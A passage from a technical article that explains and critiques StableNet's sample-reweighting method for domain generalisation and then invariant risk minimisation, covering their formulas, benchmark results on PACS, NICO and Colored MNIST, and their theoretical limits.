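Here G marks a saved ("global") group and L the current ("local") batch. StableNet calculates the dependence score on all (k + 1)B rows, but adjusts only the B weights of the current batch. After the training step, it updates each saved group:

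Z_Gi ← αᵢ Z_Gi + (1 − αᵢ) Z_L,

w_Gi ← αᵢ w_Gi + (1 − αᵢ) w_L.

The smoothing parameter αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly a batch's share of a group shrinks. With α = 0.9, a new batch makes up 10% of the group at first and about 3.5% ten batches later. With α = 0.1, it makes up 90% at first and 9% after the next batch. Using several groups with different values of α combines long-term and short-term memory.

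Zhang and colleagues say that using the memory reduces the storage and computation needed to learn the weights from O(N) to O(kB). Both are then proportional to the size of the memory rather than to the number of training images, N. With two saved groups and batches of 100, the score covers 300 rows, whether the training set has ten thousand images or a million.

The memory gives the current batch some context, but it cannot supply images that the batch lacks. If only 1% of the training images break a spurious correlation, about 37% of batches of 100 contain none of them. Reweighting such a batch cannot remove the correlation, even if it can be detected from the memory. Each batch also has the same total weight, so a batch with many of these images cannot count for more than a batch with none. Weights learned on the whole dataset would not have this restriction.

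At test time, StableNet computes a prediction as g(f(x)), without the sample weights or the memory. The weights only determine how strongly each training image influences the network's parameters, which are fixed once training ends. A prediction therefore takes the same amount of computation as one from an ordinary ResNet-18 and can be made for a single image.

### The algorithm and its published settings

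For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the features of the B images, Z_L = f(X_L).
2. Load the k saved groups of features and weights, and stack them with the new features.
3. Starting from equal weights, take several gradient steps on the weights of the current batch to lower the total dependence score. The learning rate for this step is 3.0, and a regulariser with strength 0.3 discourages large weights.
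4. Multiply each image's loss by its weight, add up the results, and update f and g.
5. Blend the batch's features and weights into the saved groups.

The regulariser in step 3 is a form of weight decay that penalises the squares of the sample weights. Since their sum is fixed, the penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal. It therefore helps keep the effective sample size large, but leaves more dependence between features.

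The rest of the training is similar to that of an ordinary image network. The table lists the settings for the four datasets Zhang and colleagues used to test StableNet. One of them, MNIST-M, consists of handwritten digits blended into patches of photographs.

| | PACS and VLCS | NICO | MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18, not pretrained | Small network with four convolutional layers |
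| Passes through the data (epochs) | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Learning rate falls to a tenth | at epoch 24 | at epoch 30 | at epoch 20 |
| Weight decay for the network | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The layer before the classifier in the MNIST-M network has only 16 features, which form 120 pairs. Making these features independent is a much smaller task than doing the same for the 512 features of ResNet-18.

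Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of saved groups, the smoothing parameters, the batch size or the number of gradient steps on the weights. These settings determine how effective the weights can be, so nobody can reproduce the method exactly from the paper alone. The appendix formula for updating the saved weights also mistakenly contains the saved features, but the version in the main text is correct.

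The official code repository, *StableNet*, includes a warning that three settings need careful tuning: lrbl, epochb and lambdap. Judging by their names, these are the learning rate for the sample weights, the number of steps used to optimise them and the strength of the regulariser. According to the warning, their effect can vary with the task, software, hardware and even random seed, so results may differ when the code is moved to a new setting. This sensitivity is a drawback for a method meant for unknown target domains.

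### A problem in the weighted covariance

The published formula for the weighted covariance does not measure what the method needs. For one function u of feature A and one function v of feature B, write uᵢ and vᵢ for their values on example i. The covariance in the weighted data is

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢvᵢ − ū·v̄,

where ū = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ and v̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ are the weighted means. This is zero when the weights make u and v uncorrelated.

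Equation 6 of the StableNet paper instead multiplies each value by its weight first, then subtracts the mean:

(1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (wᵢuᵢ − ū)(wᵢvᵢ − v̄).

For large n, this works out to

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ²uᵢvᵢ − ū·v̄.

The weights in the first term are now squared, so the formula gives the covariance of the products w·u and w·v in the original data, which is a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues print the same formula in the conference version, so it is probably not a slip confined to the preprint.

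For example, suppose two features, A and B, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of cases. For simplicity, this example uses A and B themselves instead of their cosines. Giving a weight of 5/9 to examples where they agree and 5 to examples where they disagree makes the two features independent.

| Weights | Agree | Disagree | Actual correlation in the weighted data | Value of the published formula | Effective sample size |
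|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Best under the published formula | 5/6 | 5/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 80% |
| Correct | 5/9 | 5 | 0 | −2.22 | 36% |

The published formula squares the weights, so its penalty reaches zero when a disagreeing example counts three times as much as an agreeing one. Independence requires a factor of nine, so these weights leave a correlation of 0.50. The formula gives the correct weights, with the factor of nine, a much larger penalty than equal weights.

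The published formula also differs from the correct covariance when the functions have means other than zero, as random cosines usually do. Suppose that u and v both equal 1 for every example. The correct covariance is zero under any weights, because a constant cannot depend on anything. The published formula instead gives the variance of the weights, which is zero only if they are all equal. In the example with A and B, this extra penalty would pull the weights closer to equality and leave an even higher correlation.

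If implemented exactly as written, the published method only partly decorrelates the features. This may not make its predictions worse, because the milder weights in the example keep an effective sample size of 80%, and noise from uneven weights often cancelled the benefit of independence in the linear experiments. But the theorems about independent features would not apply to these weights. The correct formula takes no more code, so readers cannot tell from the equation alone which formula produced the published results. Anyone reimplementing StableNet to make the features independent would need the correct formula.

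### What happens when the memory mixes images

The memory update combines rows by their position in the batch. For example, it averages the seventh row of a saved group with the seventh image of the new batch, even though the two are unrelated. After a few updates, each saved row is a blend of many images. If one image has fur and water and the next has neither, their average has half of each, a combination that may not occur in any real image.

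Blending preserves the average value of each feature but reduces the variation around it. If the batches are independent and the network changes slowly, the variance of a saved feature settles at

(1 − α)/(1 + α)

times its variance across real images. With α = 0.9 this is about 5%, and with α = 0.1 it is about 82%. The covariance between two features shrinks by the same factor. Long-term groups therefore record the average features well, but contribute little information about how the features vary together.

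Averaging weakens non-linear dependence more than linear dependence. It leaves ordinary correlation unchanged, because the variances and the covariance shrink by the same factor. But averages of many values approach a joint normal distribution, in which uncorrelated variables are independent. If a long-term group stores blends of A and B = A² from the earlier example, the blended values are uncorrelated and almost independent. StableNet applies the cosines after the blending, so it detects little of the original non-linear dependence.

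Averaging the weights and features separately also loses the link between each weight and its features. Suppose one image has a weight of 5 and a feature value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a feature value of 0. Their weighted values are 5 and 0, which average 2.5. The blended row has a weight of 3 and a feature value of 0.5, so its weighted value is only 1.5.

As a result, the memory can show a correlation that earlier weights had already removed. For example, suppose the features A and B agree in 90% of cases, with one saved group and α = 0.5. The saved rows would have a weighted covariance of about 0.15, even if every earlier batch had ideal weights and StableNet used the correct covariance formula. The current batch would then have to overcorrect to about −0.15 to bring the combined covariance to zero.

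These distortions are smallest when α is low, because each saved row then comes mostly from one recent image. Storing the last k batches unchanged would avoid the blending, take the same amount of space and keep every image's features together with its weight, but the memory would reach back only k batches. The smoothed memory covers a longer period and still has some practical value, since larger memories made StableNet's accuracy less variable in ablation experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

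## What tests of Deep Stable Learning have shown

StableNet was 3 to 13 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained in the ordinary way, in every dataset average that Zhang and colleagues published. On NICO++, a larger benchmark that some of the same researchers helped create, its lead was about one point in the standard test and about three points in a test with built-in spurious correlations. The theory of stable learning only partly explains these gains.

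### The four settings in the original paper

Zhang and colleagues compared StableNet with plain training (ERM) and with four other methods that need no domain labels:

- JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images.
- M-ADA generates extra training images.
- DG-MMLD clusters the images into guessed domains and looks for features that the clusters share.
- RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most, which forces it to learn others.

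In the *unbalanced* setting, one source domain supplies about five times as many images as each of the other two. For instance, when photos are the target, the network trains on 3,929 sketches, 779 art paintings and 779 cartoons.

In the *unbalanced and flexible* setting, each class has its own dominant domain and its own target domain. On PACS, the training images of giraffes are mostly photos and the test images are sketches, while the training images of elephants are mostly cartoons and the test images are photos. On NICO, each class has ten contexts, eight for training and two for testing.

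The *adversarial* setting adds misleading backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto patches from 200 photographs. For each digit, one photograph dominated the backgrounds of the training images, but in the test data it appeared behind a different digit.

The *classic* setting is the usual leave-one-out test, with source domains of comparable size.

The table gives average percentage accuracy over three runs. The unbalanced rows use a ratio of 5:1:1, and in the MNIST-M row the dominant background makes up 95% of each class.

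| Setting | Dataset | Plain training | RSC | DG-MMLD | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | PACS | 72.93 | 76.06 | 72.59 | 79.66 |
| Unbalanced | VLCS | 61.54 | 64.33 | 61.89 | 67.99 |
| Unbalanced, flexible | PACS | 39.02 | 39.49 | 42.65 | 45.14 |
| Unbalanced, flexible | VLCS | 73.77 | 74.81 | 78.96 | 79.15 |
| Unbalanced, flexible | NICO | 51.71 | 57.59 | 47.18 | 59.76 |
| Adversarial | MNIST-M | 66.11 | 65.12 | 71.39 | 75.46 |
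| Classic | PACS | 79.90 | 85.15 | 81.83 | 84.69 |
| Classic | VLCS | 72.48 | 76.16 | 76.18 | 77.65 |

StableNet beat plain training in every row, by 4.8 to 9.4 points. Its lead over the best competitor was much smaller, and on classic PACS it scored slightly below RSC. On that benchmark, it still beat four methods that use domain labels, whose averages ranged from 80.72% to 81.70%.

The low scores on flexible PACS are probably due to how Zhang and colleagues divided the data. About two thirds of the test images are sketches of dogs, giraffes and people. The network trained on sketches of elephants, guitars, horses and houses but on none of those three classes, so sketch style was evidence for the wrong classes.

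The MNIST-M results fit the idea behind stable learning best, because the lead over plain training grew with the strength of the spurious correlation. It was 0.4 points with random backgrounds, 1.6 points when the dominant background made up half of each class, 5.6 points at 80% and 9.4 points at 95%. (DG-MMLD was ahead of StableNet at 80%, with 88.44% against 87.04%.)

However, independence between digit and background is very unlikely to explain the improvement in accuracy. According to the appendix, Zhang and colleagues split the 200 backgrounds into ten subsets, one for each class. If no two classes share a subset, every training image of a 3 has a background that no other digit has, and no weighting of the images can make digit and background independent. Weighting can still give more influence to the less common backgrounds within a class, so that the network is trained on a more varied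 mix of backgrounds for each digit. That could improve accuracy even if the features remain dependent.

### Other ratios, and an error in the text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the unbalanced test with ratios of 3:1:1 and 2:1:1. If StableNet helps by correcting the imbalance, its lead over plain training should shrink as the domains become more equal.

| Ratio of source domains | Lead on PACS | Lead on VLCS |
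|---|---|---|
| 5:1:1 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 3:1:1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 2:1:1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Classic | 4.8 | 5.2 |

StableNet's lead was largest at 5:1:1 but did not shrink steadily after that. Most of the lead remained in the classic setting, so StableNet must have some benefit beyond correcting the imbalance.

In the 3:1:1 results, StableNet had the highest average on VLCS, at 68.64%. On the PASCAL photos, however, it scored 63.65%, behind RSC at 65.32%, DG-MMLD at 64.96% and JiGen at 64.42%. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own table, but in their text they mistakenly write that StableNet beat all the other methods on every VLCS target.

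### How precise the results are

The test sets in the unbalanced setting are small. For PACS they contain 784 sketches, 466 cartoons, 407 art paintings and 331 photos, and the Caltech test set in VLCS has only 196 images. StableNet beat RSC on photos by 94.24% to 93.93%, a difference of one image. It beat plain training on art paintings by 80.16% to 68.41%, a difference of 48 images, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small number of test images alone gives the PACS average a standard error of about 0.9 points.

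Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs but did not publish the variation between them. Their PACS results suggest that it was considerable. From 3:1:1 to 2:1:1, accuracy fell from 78.07% to 75.52% for plain training, from 82.44% to 80.42% for StableNet and from 81.20% to 78.34% for RSC. It should have risen, because the network trains on the same dominant domains at both ratios and sees more images from the other two at 2:1:1. Differences of one or two points between methods in these tables therefore mean little, but a lead of six or seven points over plain training is harder to dismiss as noise.

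Tuning is a further concern. For JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC, Zhang and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which were chosen for other tests. They do not explain how they chose StableNet's settings. M-ADA scored 50.46% on classic VLCS, 22 points below plain training, so at least one competing method was a poor match for the test.

### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations on NICO, removing or changing one part of StableNet at a time to see how much it mattered. They published the results as plots, without exact numbers. StableNet did better when it removed non-linear dependence than when it removed only linear correlation, which supports the use of random cosines. A larger memory of earlier batches raised accuracy slightly and made it less variable.

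Two further comparisons are relevant to why the weights help. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network finds difficult, scored 76.09% on PACS and 59.92% on VLCS at 3:1:1, below plain training on both. So emphasising difficult images is not enough to reproduce StableNet's gain. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to produce disentangled features, but these networks did not beat plain training in any setting.

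The tests lack a useful control, which would be to shuffle StableNet's weights among the images in a batch. Shuffling would keep the weights just as uneven but break their link to the features. If shuffled weights helped as much, the gain would come from something like added noise in training. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how dependent the features remained after weighting, so the paper does not establish that StableNet made the features nearly independent.

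### The NICO++ comparison

In the NICO++ paper, Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet and 15 other methods, nearly all of them with the larger ResNet-50. The test is not independent, because several people, including Xingxuan Zhang and Peng Cui, worked on both this paper and the StableNet paper. But they had less reason to favour StableNet here, because the paper's purpose was to present a dataset.

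Each network was trained on six of the ten shared contexts and tested on the other four. In split 1, the test contexts vary in kind and include winter, outdoor and dark scenes. In split 2, the test contexts are autumn, winter, dark and dim, which all relate to season or light. The table gives the average accuracy over the four test contexts, for three runs.

| Method | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
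| Plain training | 77.62 | 79.08 |
| RSC | 78.27 | 79.47 |
| StableNet | 78.84 | 80.15 |
| JiGen | 79.18 | 79.63 |
| CORAL (matches features across domains) | 79.24 | 80.56 |
| EoA (averages weights and combines several networks) | 79.45 | 80.67 |
| SWAD (averages network weights) | 79.50 | 80.00 |
| Training on the test contexts as well | 85.53 | 86.29 |

StableNet came fifth on split 1 and third on split 2. It beat plain training by 1.2 and 1.1 points, closing about 15% of the gap to a network trained on images from the test contexts. These gains are small but probably real, because StableNet's accuracy on NICO++ had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points across random seeds. The standard deviation on PACS was 1.25 points, which is another reason to distrust small differences in the original tables.

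Much of the gain came from a single context in each split. StableNet was 2.9 points better than plain training on outdoor scenes in split 1 and 2.7 points better on winter scenes in split 2, but only 0.2 to 1.1 points better on the others. As a result, its accuracy varied more between the contexts of split 2 than any other method's did. StableNet beat plain training on all four contexts, but it did not achieve the uniform performance that stable learning aims for.

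The NICO++ paper also includes two versions of a flexible test, where the contexts differ from class to class. In the random version, a context can appear with one class in training and another in testing, so it can mislead the network. In the compositional version, the dominant training contexts never appear in the test data, so their links to classes cannot mislead the network.

| Method | Random | Compositional |
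|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.19 | 78.01 |
| EoA | 76.22 | 79.62 |
| StableNet | 77.37 | 78.19 |

StableNet was the best of 11 methods in the random version, beating plain training by 3.2 points. In the compositional version it beat plain training by only 0.2 points, and three other methods did better. Together with the MNIST-M results, this is the clearest evidence that StableNet reduces reliance on spurious correlations. It also suggests that the method helps little when a shift only introduces unfamiliar scenes.

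### Extensions to graphs and recommendation

StableGNN (2021) applies the same idea to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. Peng Cui also co-wrote this paper.

*Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to recommender systems. The paper, by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and elsewhere, shares no authors with StableNet. It studied networks that describe each user by several interests. If a shop often shows dog and cat products together, such a network may recommend cat food because of an interest in dogs. The paper's method, DESMIL, weights each training example based on the dependence between the user's interests, which it measures with HSIC instead of random cosines.

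On an Amazon book dataset, DESMIL's top 50 recommendations contained 11.06% of the relevant items, against 9.35% for ComiRec, a similar network without the weights. On the company's own data, the figures were 12.87% and 11.51%. These results are averages of five runs. But Liu and colleagues divided the data by user, so the training and test sets had similar distributions, and the results are weak evidence of how well DESMIL handles distribution shift. They also trained on the earlier half of each user's history and tested on later parts, which is closer to an OOD test. DESMIL again beat ComiRec at every division they tried.

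DESMIL's weights work differently from StableNet's, however. The published formula measures dependence between interests within a single user's description, whereas StableNet measures dependence between features across many images. Unlike StableNet, DESMIL also does not require the weights to average 1. A weight of zero shrinks all of a user's interests to zero and so removes the measured dependence. On the book data, most weights lay between 0.8 and 1.0, with some near zero. DESMIL therefore mainly gives less weight to users whose interests are closely linked. Its success shows that this can improve recommendations, but does not confirm that StableNet makes features independent.

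### Do weights matter once a network fits its training data?

A more basic objection applies to every method that weights examples. Large networks can usually fit all their training images, and the weights then have little effect on the loss. Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the effect of weights on deep networks fades as training continues. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in certain cases it disappears.

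A small linear model shows why. Suppose it has three coefficients, all starting at zero, and two training examples: x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1, and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label −1. With squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of x₁ and a multiple of x₂, so the coefficients always have the form a·x₁ + b·x₂. To fit both labels exactly, a and b must satisfy

2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1.

The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, which gives the coefficients (1, −1, 0). Counting the second example nine times as heavily changes how fast a and b approach these values, but not the values themselves.

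Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. The model ended with the same coefficients under plain training, fixed weights and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. A weak penalty on large changes to the coefficients made no difference, while a strong one changed the result but also prevented the model from fitting the training data.

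They extended the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss. If all layers have width d, the difference between the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/4). StableNet does not meet the conditions of this theorem:

| Condition | StableNet |
|---|---|
| Each example's weight settles at a positive constant | It relearns the weights for every batch, and a weight may be zero |
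| The network is fully connected, extremely wide and has smooth activation functions | ResNet-18 is convolutional, has limited width and uses an activation function with a kink |
| The features hardly change during training | The features change as the network trains |
| Training continues indefinitely | Training stops after 30 or 60 epochs |
| The loss is the squared error | The loss is the cross-entropy |

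Zhai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for classifiers trained with a penalty on changes to the network. If the training loss is small enough, the network makes the same confident predictions whatever the weights. But this theorem also requires a very wide network and weights that converge, so it does not cover StableNet either. They explain that without the penalty, their method of proof fails for neural classifiers because the network's parameters grow without limit.

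StableNet's changing weights are not enough to avoid the problem. In the linear example, the model would still reach (1, −1, 0) even if the weights changed at every step, provided that the training error went to zero. In practice, StableNet more likely avoids the problem because its features change and training stops early. While the network still makes errors on the training data, the weights influence which features it learns, and this effect may last after it fits the data.

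The measured gains show that StableNet and plain training reach different solutions after a normal training run, but the difference could still fade with longer training. Zhang and colleagues do not report StableNet's training loss or compare its accuracy with that of plain training over many more epochs. If the objection holds, such a comparison should show StableNet's lead shrinking as training continues. Zhai and colleagues also suggest a possible remedy, a loss that falls more slowly on examples the model already classifies well. With such a loss, the weights do affect the final solution for linear classifiers.

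### Pairwise and mutual independence

The theorems of Xu and colleagues apply to weights that make all the features mutually independent, meaning that no combination of features carries information about the others. StableNet only makes pairs of features independent, a limit that Xu and colleagues don't mention when they describe it as a way to achieve statistical independence.

In the worked example for linear models, every pair of features is already independent, so StableNet would leave V's coefficient at 0.8.

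Pairwise independence is enough in a simpler case. Suppose that each stable feature makes a separate contribution to the label, so that

f(S) = f₁(S₁) + f₂(S₂) + … .

If the weights make every pair of features independent, then V is uncorrelated with every term and therefore with their sum, so a weighted linear regression again gives V a coefficient of zero. This result is not guaranteed when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another.

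A deep network might compute the interaction in the worked example, S₁·S₂, as a feature. StableNet would then detect that this feature and V agree in 90% of cases. But an unweighted regression that includes the feature already gives V a coefficient of zero, so in this example the pairwise score detects the problem only when the weights are unnecessary.

Checking larger groups of features would take much more computation. The 512 features of ResNet-18 form about 22 million groups of three, about 170 times the number of pairs. SRDO avoids listing the groups, and in simulations by Xu and colleagues it usually selected the stable features more reliably than DWR. But DWR also misses non-linear dependence, so it is unclear from these simulations how much of its disadvantage comes from checking only pairs.

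### When the network learns its own features

In the theory, the features are given, but StableNet learns its features, and a learned feature may mix stable and unstable properties of the image. Making the learned features independent therefore does not necessarily make those properties independent.

For example, let "fur" and "water" be two properties of an image that follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that the network computes

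z₁ = fur + water and z₂ = fur − water.

The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is the variance of fur minus the variance of water, which is zero. Because the distribution is normal, z₁ and z₂ are also independent. StableNet would therefore have nothing to correct, although fur and water are still strongly correlated. The theorems of Xu and colleagues would not help either. If the label depends on fur, which equals (z₁ + z₂)/2, both learned features are needed to predict it, so both belong to the minimal stable variable set.

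The relation between learned features and labels may change even when the relation between whole images and labels stays the same, which would break another of the theory's conditions.

One defence of StableNet is that networks may often learn features that correspond roughly to separate properties, and that the weights could encourage this by making shortcuts less useful. Pretraining on ImageNet might supply such features from the start, but the method does not depend on it. In the original NICO test, the network started from random parameters and StableNet still beat plain training by eight points. This is evidence that the weights can help while a network learns features from scratch, though the theory for fixed features does not predict it.

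## Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the training domains and discards correlations that change between them. It therefore requires a label for the domain of each training image, unlike StableNet, which weights the images without such labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with pictures of cows. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Comparing the two sets, rather than pooling them, shows that the link between cows and pasture varies, so a classifier should not rely on it.

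IRM splits a predictor into a part Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain. If Rᵉ is the expected loss in domain e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training domain e.

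The problem has two levels because checking the condition for a given Φ requires finding the best classifier in each domain. For the usual losses, the condition means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every domain where those features occur.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression example. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The table shows the least-squares coefficients.

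| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM would rely mostly on X₂, which follows Y more closely, and its error could grow without limit in a domain where X₂ stopped following Y. X₁ is the cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor that remains optimal under every permitted change to the system uses only the direct causes of Y.

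The method needs training domains in which the spurious correlation varies. If 85% of cows stood on pasture in both countries, pasture would look like as stable a predictor as the animal's shape. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies IRM on shortcuts in text classification, calls variation between the training domains crucial. Datasets often lack domain labels, and *ProME* (2026) tries to infer useful groups from the data.

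### Turning the condition into a penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly is too hard for a deep network. A simpler approach, penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each domain, fails in the regression example. As Φ shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier's coefficient for X₂ keeps growing to compensate, so the penalty is discontinuous where X₂ disappears.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a gradient instead. They also fix the classifier, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging w, without changing any prediction. In the practical version, IRMv1, Φ is the whole predictor and w is just the number 1:

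minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures how the loss in domain e would change if all the outputs were scaled up slightly. The usual losses are convex in w, so the derivative at w = 1 is zero exactly when no rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss in that domain. A positive derivative means the outputs are too large, and a negative one means they are too small.

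For example, let labels and colours each be +1 or −1, and let the predictor output c times the colour. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one domain and 90% in the other, so the product of colour and label averages 0.6 and 0.8. With half the squared error as the loss, the slopes are

c² − 0.6c and c² − 0.8c.

At c = 0.7 the slopes are +0.07 and −0.07, so the predictor is overconfident in one domain and underconfident in the other. Both slopes are zero only at c = 0. A feature that matches the label in 75% of cases in both domains has the slope c² − 0.5c in each, which is zero at c = 0.5. A large λ therefore favours this second feature, although it predicts the training labels less well than the first.

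### Colored MNIST

These percentages come from Colored MNIST, the test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label, with a different error rate in each domain.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Target domain |
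|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

No classifier can score more than 75% from shape alone, because of the flipped labels. A classifier that uses only colour would score 85% on the training domains and 10% on the target. The table gives the accuracies Arjovsky and colleagues report, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Training domains | Target domain |
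|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher on the target, where it came within about six points of a network trained on images without colour. ERM scored more than 85% in training, which is impossible for a rule based only on shape and colour, so it had presumably memorised some of the images.

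However, the comparison favoured IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy on the target domain, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still generally had a clearly lower target loss than ERM. But choosing the model by its results on the training domains would have selected one that did worse on the target than always predicting zero, and there was no principled way to choose λ.

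### How many domains are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that linear IRM can recover a predictor that is invariant across all domains if the training domains are diverse enough. The number of training domains required can grow with the number of inputs, which would be impractical when the inputs are pixels. They suspect that far fewer are often enough, as in Colored MNIST.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper condition for classification. In their model, the invariant features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the averages of the environmental features for each class vary between domains. The input is a mixture of both kinds. If the mixture is linear and there is unlimited data, the result depends on the number of environmental features, dₑ:

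- With more than dₑ training domains, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the invariant features, except in degenerate cases.
- With dₑ domains or fewer, and linearly independent class averages, the best solution also uses environmental features. It has a lower training loss than the predictor IRM is meant to find.

For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their averages for dogs are 2 and 1 in one domain and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for cats. Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum averages 3 for dogs and −3 for cats in both domains, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. A third domain with averages of 2 and 2 for dogs would show that the sum is also unstable, because it would average 4 there.

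Colored MNIST has enough training domains by this count, with two domains and one environmental feature, colour. The usual test on PACS has only three source domains, and photos, cartoons and sketches surely differ in more than two ways.

When the mixture is non-linear, no number of training domains guarantees that IRM will succeed. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, one such predictor uses only the invariant features on all but about four in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In a target domain far enough from all the training domains, it makes almost the same predictions as ERM, and nearly all of those predictions are wrong if the correlations reverse strongly enough.

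This theorem proves that a bad solution with a low penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that a network can identify which domain an input comes from. Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because the same combinations of shape and colour occur in every domain. The result is still a serious concern for photographs, where domains may overlap very little and nobody can check what a network does far from its training data.

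### What a single slope can miss

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss. A predictor can pass this check with outputs that are too high for some inputs and too low for others, if the errors cancel. Kamath and colleagues found such a case in a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, shape and colour. The shape bit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, and the colour bit does so in 20% of cases in one training domain and 25% in the other.

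The table shows how strongly a predictor favours the label suggested by shape, with an output of 1 meaning certainty. The predictor is the one with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the IRMv1 condition.

| | Its output | Best output, domain 1 | Best output, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape and colour disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

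The outputs are wrong in all four cases, yet the slope is zero in both domains. An invariant predictor would output 0.8 whatever the colour. The losses, again half the squared error, show the cost in a target domain where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of cases:

| | ERM | Full IRM | IRMv1 condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training domain 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
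| Target domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical condition leads to a worse target loss than ordinary training. More training domains do not help as long as colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each. However, all three predictors choose the label that shape suggests, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss.

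Even the full IRM objective can lead to a poor predictor if several predictors are invariant. Their losses may vary between domains, so the predictor with the lowest training loss may not be the safest in other domains.

Sampling error is another problem for IRMv1. In one example with three domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the noise rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After this change, only a model that output zero for every image satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly. A moderate λ allows small violations, but it must be large enough to remove the spurious feature and small enough to keep the useful one. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing robustness to changes in data source, notes that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and the strength of the spurious correlation. It cites a 2021 study of natural language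 inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM performed little better than ERM.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, which reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for each output to match across domains, whereas MRI requires the average output for each label to match. On an easier variant of Colored MNIST, the target loss was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI, compared with 0.24 for an oracle. On a harder variant, MRI only narrowly beat IRMv1, with a loss of 0.64 against 0.69. A classifier that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69, and with a simpler optimiser IRMv1 ended at that loss on both variants, even in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such a collapse to stable but uninformative features among the main ways invariant training fails, along with too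 few domains and poor optimisation.

### Risk extrapolation

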